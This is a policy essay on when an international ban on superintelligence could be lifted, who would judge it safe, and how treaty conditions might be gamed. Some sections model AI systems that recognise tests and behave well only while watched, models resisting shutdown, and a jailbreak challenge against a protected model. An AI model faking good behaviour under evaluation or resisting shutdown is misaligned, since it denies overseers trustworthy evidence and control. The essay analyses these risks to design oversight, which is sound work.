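The signatories also disagree about what they are waiting for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the proposal a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio sets a much higher standard: he wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or misuse. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If so, no evidence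 could meet the first condition. Two funders of alignment research explain in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* that they signed because work like theirs needs more time. Accommodating such different views probably helped the institute collect signatures, but it would make the conditions hard to apply.

Nobody has specified how broad the consensus must be. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 62% gave a lower chance. An impatient government could cite the 62% as a clear majority of experts who think the risk is small, while a cautious one could point to the 38% who see a serious chance of disaster.

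Public buy-in is only a little easier to measure. Alongside the Statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but people can want regulation and still want their country to build it first. If a poll could end the ban, both sides would have reason to overstate the results in this way. The poll also covered only Americans, while the ban would apply to every country.

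The MIRI researchers have a longer list. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once four things exist:

- an alignment research field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single AI development project that the whole world monitors and that proceeds with due caution

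Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. In the conference version of their paper, they present the agreement as a way to put the Statement into practice, though their list leaves out public buy-in.

These conditions appear only in the discussion accompanying the draft agreement, not in its articles, and Scher and colleagues consider the details open to debate. Legally, the United States and China could therefore agree to end the ban or keep it, whether or not the conditions had been met.

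This vagueness is defensible, because whoever lifts the ban may do so decades from now and will know far more about AI than anyone does today. But a government that joins a halt on these terms cannot tell what it has agreed to wait for, and its successors will have no agreed standard to hold the other members to.

### If the ban waited for people

Neither list mentions enhanced humans or emulations, even though Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers will do the work. A treaty that made such people a condition for lifting the ban could end it as soon as they existed, or only after they concluded that somebody could build superintelligence safely.

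It would be hard to confirm that sufficiently enhanced humans or emulations exist. Psychologists score IQ tests by comparing each person with a large sample of others, and no sample contains anybody with an IQ of 205, the level Benson-Tilsen is aiming for. A genetic score would not settle the matter either, because such scores may stop predicting intelligence that far outside the normal range. For emulations, inspectors would have to tell a real one from a program that only imitated the person, and the laboratory that built it would want them to conclude that it was real.

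Even a certain answer would only show that somebody was available to start the research.

The researchers' verdict would at least be about safety, but governments would be asking for it because nobody else could judge the question, so they would have to take the answer largely on trust. They could test the researchers' judgment on smaller questions first. Before each experiment on a permitted model, the researchers would write down what they expected to happen and how sure they were, and officials would count how often they were right. The record would need to be long, because someone who is wrong about one confident prediction in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. Even a long record would cover only questions that safe experiments can answer, and no safe experiment can establish whether the first superintelligence will obey its makers.

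The treaty would also need a rule for cases where researchers disagree about a method. If eighty out of a hundred approved it, the other twenty might have been more careful. A hundred copies of one emulated researcher should count as roughly one opinion. The researchers might also reject the method, and governments that had waited fifty years would then be tempted to look for others who would approve it.

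It would make more sense for the existence of enhanced researchers and their verdict on safety to serve different purposes. Once these researchers existed, the treaty could let them do supervised work that it forbade to others. Their verdict could later count towards lifting the ban, but only together with evidence that people outside the group could check.

### How existing treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the problem in much more detail. He assumes a limit on training computation like MIRI's, which members would raise in steps as they met each condition. In his scenario, China and the NATO countries have signed, but a few weaker AI powers have not. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

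Finke first reviewed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave before then.

Some of those countries did leave, and one treaty expired, but in no case had anyone found that the danger had passed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships for at least about fourteen years, after which any member could end it by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no expiry date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether that was valid. Russia suspended its participation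 in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

One reason is that most of these treaties restrict things their members have no plans to bring back. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, needs no clause on when biological weapons would be allowed again. A temporary ban on superintelligence is unusual because its members intend to build it one day. The moratoria on recombinant DNA and commercial whaling are closer precedents, but neither defined precisely what would end it.

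Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members can end any treaty if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause. A single member generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless the treaty's wording or nature implies a right to withdraw, or circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but thinks one likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI.

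### Seven kinds of condition

Finke grades seven possible arrangements on four tests. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks are under control, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the world has met the condition. Sovereignty is how free a country remains to change its mind and leave. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

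| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
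| Members specify the condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

He ranks accuracy as the most important test, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections. He also assumes that they expect large economic benefits from AI, so they want to know promptly when it is safe to continue. For a long halt, verifiability may deserve a higher place, because an accurate condition is of little use if the United States and China cannot agree that the world has met it.

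No arrangement rates high on both accuracy and verifiability. The only one with high accuracy is progress in preparedness, Finke's term for everything that reduces the risks, from alignment research to plans for mass unemployment. A condition that measured all of that would be accurate almost by definition. But Finke says how to measure it is an open problem, so the high rating is for a condition nobody has written yet.

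He sketches some possible tests for lifting the ban. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and the ban would end if keeping it no longer changed that chance much. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and some would refuse to join a treaty that bound them to the council's opinion. The council could instead judge solutions to a fixed list of problems, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prizes.

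One such problem might be building a useful AI with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules. Another might be explaining everything a capable model does in terms of concepts that people understand. Researchers are far from being able to do either with today's large models, and Finke warns that no single item on his list would be enough.

A more practical candidate is a system whose safeguards nobody can break. Finke describes a trial in which outside testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a treaty had relaxed its limits after the first trial, it would have relied on evidence that the public challenge later undermined.

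He also considers a treaty that would directly ban dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. It would not need to be relaxed to allow systems without those abilities, because they would be legal from the start. But inspectors would need tests that developers could not cheat. The ban would also be permanent unless somebody added a condition for lifting it, so people who want to build superintelligence eventually would still have to decide what that condition should be.

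### Whether five years can suit a wait of decades

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, any member could withdraw with four months' notice.

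Finke's model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members promised in 1985 to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But Finke would impose limits on AI first and set the conditions for lifting them later. A few years under the limits would show how they affected safety research, which should help the organisation write better conditions.

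The organisation would use the five years to write the conditions for lifting the ban, and the world could then take much longer to meet them, which matters because the plan may need until the 2060s. If the members agreed in the fifth year to wait for enhanced researchers and a method that those researchers had tested, the halt could continue for another forty years.

If they don't agree, a halt that began in 2027 would end in 2032, or in 2034 with the extension. Even on a fast schedule for repeated embryo selection, biologists would not have safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells until about 2036. The ban would therefore end before anyone had conceived the first of the enhanced children it was meant to allow time for.

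This default would also give an advantage to a country that wanted to resume AI development, because it could reject every proposal until time ran out. A country that wanted to keep waiting would have to accept weak conditions or lose the ban. The MIRI draft reverses this advantage, because its limits stay until the Executive Council agrees to change them. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would stop a single country from blocking agreement until the deadline, but countries outside the group might not feel bound by the result.

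Repeatedly renewing a short agreement would not be much safer. Thirty years of five-year terms would need five renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed would be only 59%. Finke himself points out that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race, and that the renewal conference would give lobbyists a date to aim for.

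A better version would keep the five-year deadline for writing the conditions but leave the limits in force if the members missed it. The members might then keep putting off the decision and never make it, as happened with the whaling moratorium, so there would need to be some other penalty for missing the deadline. For example, the organisation could publish every draft, along with the name of each country that rejected it and that country's reasons.

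Finke's four-month notice period is also a problem, because it assumes a limit close to today's largest training runs. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for the largest permitted run and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members who withdrew immediately could stay ahead. But about 120 H100 chips at full speed could reach MIRI's much lower limit in a hundred days, and finding room for that many chips takes less than four months. Finke acknowledges that a lower limit could shorten the construction time. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, mainly so that inspectors can remove or disable the departing country's chips.

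A withdrawal clause, however long its notice period, lets a halt end without any finding about safety. If either the United States or China withdrew, the other would probably follow. Finke would leave the clause out if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Meeting a condition without meeting its purpose

AI companies would have a great deal of money at stake in the condition for relaxing the ban. Finke expects them to work hard to meet it whether or not the danger had passed, which they could do without lying.

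MIRI's record of solved alignment problems would depend on who decides what counts as a problem, and a company would tend to propose ones it expected to solve. It could then train its models until the measured fault disappeared while the underlying cause remained, which is what critics suspect OpenAI of doing with Astra. It could also keep submitting systems until one passed. If each version of an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing the official test, a company that submits fifty slightly different versions has a 92% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

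Expert consensus can also shift for reasons unrelated to safety. Laboratories could hire the doubters or stop funding them. Even without such a plan, people who thought alignment was hopeless would tend to leave the field during a long halt, while the optimists stayed. After thirty years, those who remained might broadly agree even though no one had changed their mind.

Finke also expects some people to try to keep the ban after it has served its purpose. Companies that sell today's models would face no competition from better ones, and a country that was behind in AI might want to keep its rivals limited. If the ban ended only after a period without AI-related incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Even a period without incidents would provide little evidence about superintelligence,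 because the world would have been using only the weaker systems that the ban allowed.

The global project on MIRI's list offers an even simpler way to block lifting the ban. If the condition required American and Chinese participation, either country could keep the ban in force by declining to join. Governments could also refuse to allow an experiment that the researchers needed to make their case, then object that the case was incomplete.

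A rule that makes a condition harder to fake usually makes it easier to obstruct. Suppose a treaty lifts the ban only when four conditions are all met, and each has a 20% chance of appearing to be met when it isn't. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four falsely appear to be met is 0.16%. But if there is also a 20% chance that somebody blocks each condition when it should be met, the chance that at least one stays blocked is 59%. Lifting the ban when any one condition is met would reverse these figures. The errors would not be independent in practice, because a company or government that could manipulate one condition would probably try to manipulate the others.

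*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, would let a majority of a fifteen-member council change the training limits. The later MIRI draft requires consensus, which makes a premature decision less likely but lets a single obstinate member block a change.

### How much a passed test should count

Suppose the members overcame all this and agreed on a safety test. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, nobody knows at first how likely a new system is to cause a catastrophe if released. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system with risk r passes a test with probability 1 − r, so the safest kind passes 99% of the time and the most dangerous kind 1% of the time.

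A pass makes the safer levels more likely. The new expected risk is an average of the seven levels, in which each counts in proportion to its chance of producing the results so far. After n passes in a row, that gives:

expected risk = Σ r(1 − r)ⁿ ÷ Σ (1 − r)ⁿ

The sums run over the seven levels. After one passed test, the numerator is 0.685 and the denominator is 3.5, so the expected risk falls from 50% to about 20%. After five passed tests, it is about 6%. In Bostrom's version, developers make the system safer between tests. The calculation here leaves the system unchanged to show the effect of testing alone, and it assumes that the tests are independent.

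These results are encouraging but less precise than they look. A system with a 20% risk has a one-in-three chance of passing five tests in a row, and after five passes there is still a 16% chance that the risk is 20%. Bostrom notes that such tests can usually pick out a terrible system but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, which is a large difference for a decision that might kill everyone.

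The tests also have to differ from one another. If all five missed the same problems, passing them would provide little more evidence than passing one, and the risk would still be about 20%. A halt would also limit researchers to testing systems much weaker than a superintelligence. If there were an even chance that the results did not carry over at all, five passes would reduce the expected risk only to 28%, halfway between 6% and the original 50%.

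The calculation fails if the system behaves well only when people are testing it. If every system could do this, they would all pass whatever their risk, and the estimate would stay at 50% however many tests anyone ran. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the system recognises every test, passes it, and then causes a catastrophe once released. Otherwise, it is one of the seven kinds and behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

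| Tests passed in a row | Expected risk if the system cannot fake | Expected risk with a 10% chance of faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 34% |
| 3 | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |
| 20 | 2% | 41% |

If the system might be faking, the risk never falls below about 31%, and it starts to rise after the third pass. Honest systems fail occasionally, so a long perfect record increasingly suggests a system that knows when people are watching. The rise partly reflects the assumption that no honest system has a risk below 1%. But even if some were perfectly safe, more passes could never rule out faking, because a faker would pass too. Even a 1% chance of faking raises the risk after five passes from 6% to 9%.

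More tests of the same kind therefore cannot make good behaviour a sound condition for lifting the ban. Governments would need evidence outside the system's control, such as an examination of its internal workings. Suppose an audit of that kind detected nine in ten systems that were faking good behaviour and never flagged an honest one. After five passed tests, a clean audit would reduce the expected risk from 32% to about 10%, whereas fifteen more passed tests would raise it to 41%.

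Somebody would have to show that the audit really caught nine out of ten faults. A separate team could train models with hidden faults and count how many the auditors found without being told where to look. A condition for relaxing the ban could require a high score on such trials. But the score would cover only faults that people had thought of and planted in models they could control, and a superintelligence might hide its intentions in ways that no one had tried.

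The record would also have to include every failure. In the same model, with no faking, five passes and one failure leave an expected risk of 18%. A company could make that risk look like 6% by quietly dropping the failed test. Bostrom adds that testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. The treaty should therefore specify which results would keep the ban in force before the first test, when nobody yet knows who would be disappointed by them.

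## Who decides that the conditions are met

A treaty could specify in advance which results would keep the ban in force, but someone would still have to interpret those results and decide whether the ban should stay. Advocates of a temporary halt have proposed or implied five candidates for this role. Each could lift the ban too early or refuse to ever lift it, though most are more prone to one mistake than the other.

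| Judge | Who appoints it | What it sees | Who can block it | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of leading states | The American and Chinese governments | Inspectors' findings and intelligence | Either government | Never lifting |
| New technical organisation | The treaty's members | Whatever members and laboratories hand over | Any member, until all have accepted its conditions | Lifting too early, because a deadlock ends the treaty |
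| Panel of scientists | Governments, usually from a list of nominees | Mostly published research | A minority, if the rule is consensus | Never lifting |
| The public | Nobody | News, campaigns and official summaries | A majority of voters | Either, depending on the mood |
| Enhanced researchers | Whoever ran the enhancement programme | Everything, including arguments others can't follow | Nobody who understands their reasons | Lifting too early |

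### Two governments with a veto each

The MIRI draft would leave the decision to its Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. Other powerful states might join later, but any change needs consensus, so every new member would add a veto. If each government independently had an 80% chance of accepting a sound alignment method, two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, and five would all do so 33% of the time.

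The council would also control its own advisers. It would appoint the Director-General who runs the technical body, for a four-year term renewable once, and could recall them early. Council members would fund the body's regular budget, and each could veto its decisions. A Director-General who announced that alignment was solved against the wishes of the US or Chinese government might be overruled and dismissed.

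Inspectors would examine the code and data of the larger training runs that the draft allows, and both governments have large intelligence services. The council would therefore know a lot about whether countries were obeying the ban, but whether an alignment method works is a different question. The council could invite other countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

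A council that needs consensus will usually err by keeping the ban, but its members could also agree to end it too soon. Scher and colleagues point out that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Suppose they estimated a 20% chance that such a project would succeed, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it did. Waiting would then carry a 10% risk, so they might accept a method with an 8% risk that they would otherwise have rejected. The method would be no safer than before, and the secret project might not exist.

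The draft also lets the Director-General change the training limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the council extends it. Scher and colleagues presumably meant this for tightening the limit after a breakthrough in algorithms, but the wording could also cover raising it because a country outside the agreement was catching up. In thirty days, 100,000 H100 chips at full speed could complete a training run about 250 times larger than the draft normally allows. The power would be safer if the Director-General could use it only to tighten the limit.

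### An organisation that sets and marks the test

Under Finke's proposal, the same organisation would draft the conditions and determine whether the world had met them. Finke thinks that because some governments fear AI more than others, the members' power to reject the organisation's proposals would keep the conditions from being too lax or too strict. Agreeing on the conditions first would also mean that most of the political fight happened before anybody knew which country a particular piece of evidence would favour. A government that had already accepted the test would find it harder to reject the result than a member of the Executive Council would.

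But if the organisation set a poor test, it would have trouble noticing. Its staff would have some reason to keep finding problems, since success could put them out of work. They would also depend on developers for evidence, and perhaps for the conditions themselves. AI companies already have rules for when they can release a model, and Finke encourages them to develop these into conditions sufficient for relaxing a treaty. The companies have thought about this in more detail than most governments, but they would be helping to decide when restrictions on themselves are lifted. The AI Futures Project lists regulators deferring too much to the companies they oversee as one way its Plan A could fail.

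### What outside judges can establish today

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, already does a smaller version of this job. It reviews the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment. The company concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

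Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

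METR found that kinds of evidence other than limited capabilities were inadequate even for today's models. A superintelligence would not have limited capabilities, so whoever had to approve one after a halt could rely only on those other kinds of evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has roughly the same access as an employee. The company wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and independence rules out owning its shares.

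This extra access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

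A treaty organisation would have the same trouble with secrecy, because good alignment research can also help people build stronger AI. Governments might have to ask the public to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence.

Others doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would normally have to let someone else audit it. These criticisms are fair, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report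 did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

An evaluator's findings also have to affect decisions, or outside evaluations may achieve little, as Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Each company currently decides how much influence these evaluations have. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) records a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

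A treaty could fix some of this by law. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Governments could make all of these compulsory, but they could not legislate a way of measuring the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

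### A panel of scientists

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific consensus, and some organization would have to declare that it had been reached. Two international groups already assess the science of AI, but neither has a mandate to certify anything.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's forty members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. The United States voted against the panel's first appointments, which is a bad sign because the panel's verdict would need American agreement.

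The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, some thirty countries nominate advisers, and about a hundred experts contribute. The experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them, but they do not recommend policies. Like the UN panel, they cannot order a laboratory to hand over its data. A halt might make their work harder, since governments would probably keep some of the most important research secret.

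Governments could give either group a stronger mandate, but its members would still have to agree. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the average to 16%. They asked other respondents about the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI, and the median was 10%. A single cause cannot be likelier than all causes together, so these answers are only rough impressions.

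Discussion does not reliably produce agreement either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics debate the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Finke suspects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently find no clear majority either, but thinks that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. A halt would work against this, because it would stop companies from building the systems that could reveal those risks. People who agree about today's models can also still expect trouble from later ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current language models fairly well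 aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

The panel's voting rule would largely determine whether it tended to reject sound methods or approve unsound ones. If each of forty members independently had a 90% chance of endorsing a sound method, they would endorse it unanimously only about 1.5% of the time. With a threshold of thirty votes, it would pass almost every time. But an unsound method persuasive enough to have a 70% chance of winning each member's vote would also pass about 30% of the time under that threshold. In practice, members who read the same papers would tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes would not be fully independent.

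### What the public could decide

Everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence, which is a good democratic reason to ask everyone. But no government or international body has held a worldwide vote, and anyone running a survey instead would have to decide whose opinions counted and how to word the question. Voters would also depend on summaries from governments, companies and campaigners. They might keep the ban because of a settled dislike of AI, as opponents of whaling have done with the ban on commercial whaling, or lift it because someone promised them a cure for cancer.

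Voters are better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate how much there is. Estimating the chance of extinction is a technical problem, but alignment researchers have no special authority on whether to accept a 1% chance in exchange for ending most disease, because that depends on what people value. A citizens' assembly could help decide how much risk to accept, though it would not improve experts' estimates of that risk. It would give randomly chosen people time to hear from experts on several sides, as ninety-nine Irish citizens did before their country's 2018 referendum on abortion.

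### Judging their own work

Enhanced researchers might produce better estimates, but relying on them is circular. Yudkowsky and Soares want them because they think present humans, like the alchemists, can't tell a real solution from one that merely convinces them. If so, a council, panel or electorate of present humans can't certify the enhanced researchers' solution either, and enhanced researchers who certified it would be judging their own work.

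Approval is evidence that a method is sound only if the judges approve sound methods more often than unsound ones. Suppose a method has an even chance of being sound. If ordinary experts would approve 90% of sound methods and 90% of unsound ones that equally clever people had devised, their approval would leave the chance at 50%. If they would approve only 30% of the unsound ones, their approval would raise it to 75%. The strength of the evidence depends on how far apart those two rates are, and nobody can measure them for the first superintelligence.

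Ordinary people might be able to confirm an alignment solution they could not have found, since checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Most people who could never have discovered a proof in geometry can follow it once it is written down. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily use this argument, because they fault the alchemists for failing at checking. If ordinary people can recognise a sound alignment method, they could also sort through the ideas of ordinary researchers or AI systems, and enhancement becomes less necessary. So the more necessary enhanced researchers are, the harder it is for anyone else to confirm that they have succeeded.

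Both claims can still be true, because a more capable researcher may find a solution simple enough for others to check. Counting on this would be a mistake, since nobody knows whether a simple solution exists.

People trust experts whose work they can't judge. A patient can choose a surgeon without understanding surgery, but hospitals have a record of how many of the surgeon's earlier patients survived. No such record would exist for the first superintelligence.

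This problem already exists on a small scale. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude, its own AI, reviews the company's assessment of the risks its models pose. Claude may well catch honest errors, but its review would be worthless if Claude had aims it wanted to hide.

### Ways to check abler minds

A computer-checked proof, of the kind mathematicians write in Lean, is the cleanest way to avoid the circularity. Finke discusses a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers would first use interpretability to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned. They would then write the safety requirements in a formal language and attach a proof that the program meets them, which a computer could check before running the program. Enhanced researchers could extract the algorithm and find the proof without anyone having to trust them, provided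 they also proved that the system would run that same algorithm.

People would still have to judge the requirements. In the example of the diamond in the vault, an AI might come with a flawless proof that the camera will always show a diamond, but a thief could meet that requirement by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Ordinary people writing the requirements for a superintelligence might not think of everything they needed to forbid, and if enhanced researchers wrote them instead, ordinary people might miss a loophole in a definition thousands of lines long. A proof also relies on a description of the chips and the outside world, and can't establish that the description is right. Many AI developers treat the whole approach as intractable.

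Rival teams could attack the method instead. This is promising because a concrete failure is easy to recognise. If a team can make a supposedly obedient model resist shutdown, even a council member with no scientific training can see that something is wrong. Failing to find a flaw proves much less. Suppose each team misses a fatal flaw 20% of the time. If the teams' mistakes were independent, three teams would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if half of the misses came from a blind spot that every team shared, the chance of them all missing it would be at least 10%, however many teams there were. Teams from the same enhancement programme would probably share many blind spots, and they might all want the ban to end.

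Scoring the researchers' predictions about weaker systems would be most useful where rival theories made different predictions, because the results would then rule some of them out. But two theories can make the same predictions about every system that is safe to build and still differ on the first one that isn't. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planets' motions very well for two centuries. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for an unknown planet to explain it. Einstein's theory explained it in 1915, and physicists now know that Newton's theory fails badly where gravity is very strong, which no amount of observing the outer planets would have revealed.

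A long record of work on easier problems would at least reveal which researchers were careless or overconfident. It would be weaker evidence of their honesty, since a group that planned to deceive everyone about superintelligence would have good reason to be honest about everything else. The most reassuring part of a record might be the mistakes the researchers reported when nobody else could have found them.

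Society could also try to certify people in stages, with each group judging a slightly more capable one. Going from an average IQ to 205 would take seven steps of one standard deviation each. If each judgment had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be only 70%. If every group had to grow up before judging the next, the process would take well over a century.

These checks would work better together, because proof covers the reasoning and rival teams can challenge the definitions it relies on. None of them establishes that the first superintelligence will behave as the weaker systems did, so it would be a mistake to ask any one body to certify that it is safe. The technical organisation could publish its estimate of the remaining risk alongside dissenters' estimates, and the enhanced researchers could contribute evidence but have no vote. Governments answerable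 to their publics would then decide whether the risk was acceptable. They could still choose badly, but they could not present a political choice as a scientific finding.

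## How long a delay is worth its cost

Whoever decides how much risk to accept also has to decide how long to wait, because people will go on dying while the ban lasts. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 2.5 billion would die during a forty-year halt. The ban would not cause those deaths, and a superintelligence could not prevent all of them. But if a safe one could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, as its supporters hope, it could save many of the people who would die in each year of delay.

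Bostrom tries to work out how long a wait would be justified. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation may kill the patient, but the untreated disease certainly will, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. In his paper he uses a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who are already alive.

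### Bostrom's model

People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so Bostrom gives them a yearly death rate, m0, of 1/40. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. The death rate then falls to m1 = 1/1400, and people live another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once.

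Suppose first that the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. If the risk of catastrophe is p, launching gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better whenever p is below 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

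Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let p fall continuously at a rate k, so that a fall of 10% a year means k = 0.105. For someone alive today, a short further delay has three effects, measured here in life-years per year of delay:

- They get to live through the delay, which is worth 1.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth kp × 1,400, or kp/m1.
- They may die before the launch, which costs m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400, or m0(1 − p)/m1.

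People should keep waiting until the gains no longer exceed the loss:

1 + kp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying both sides by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives the rule for when to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the rule gives 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table. At that point, another year of waiting would gain about 28 life-years and lose about as many.

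The table gives some of his other results, with one correction. A reader who recalculated the model found that the original entry for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year was a misprint.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
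| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
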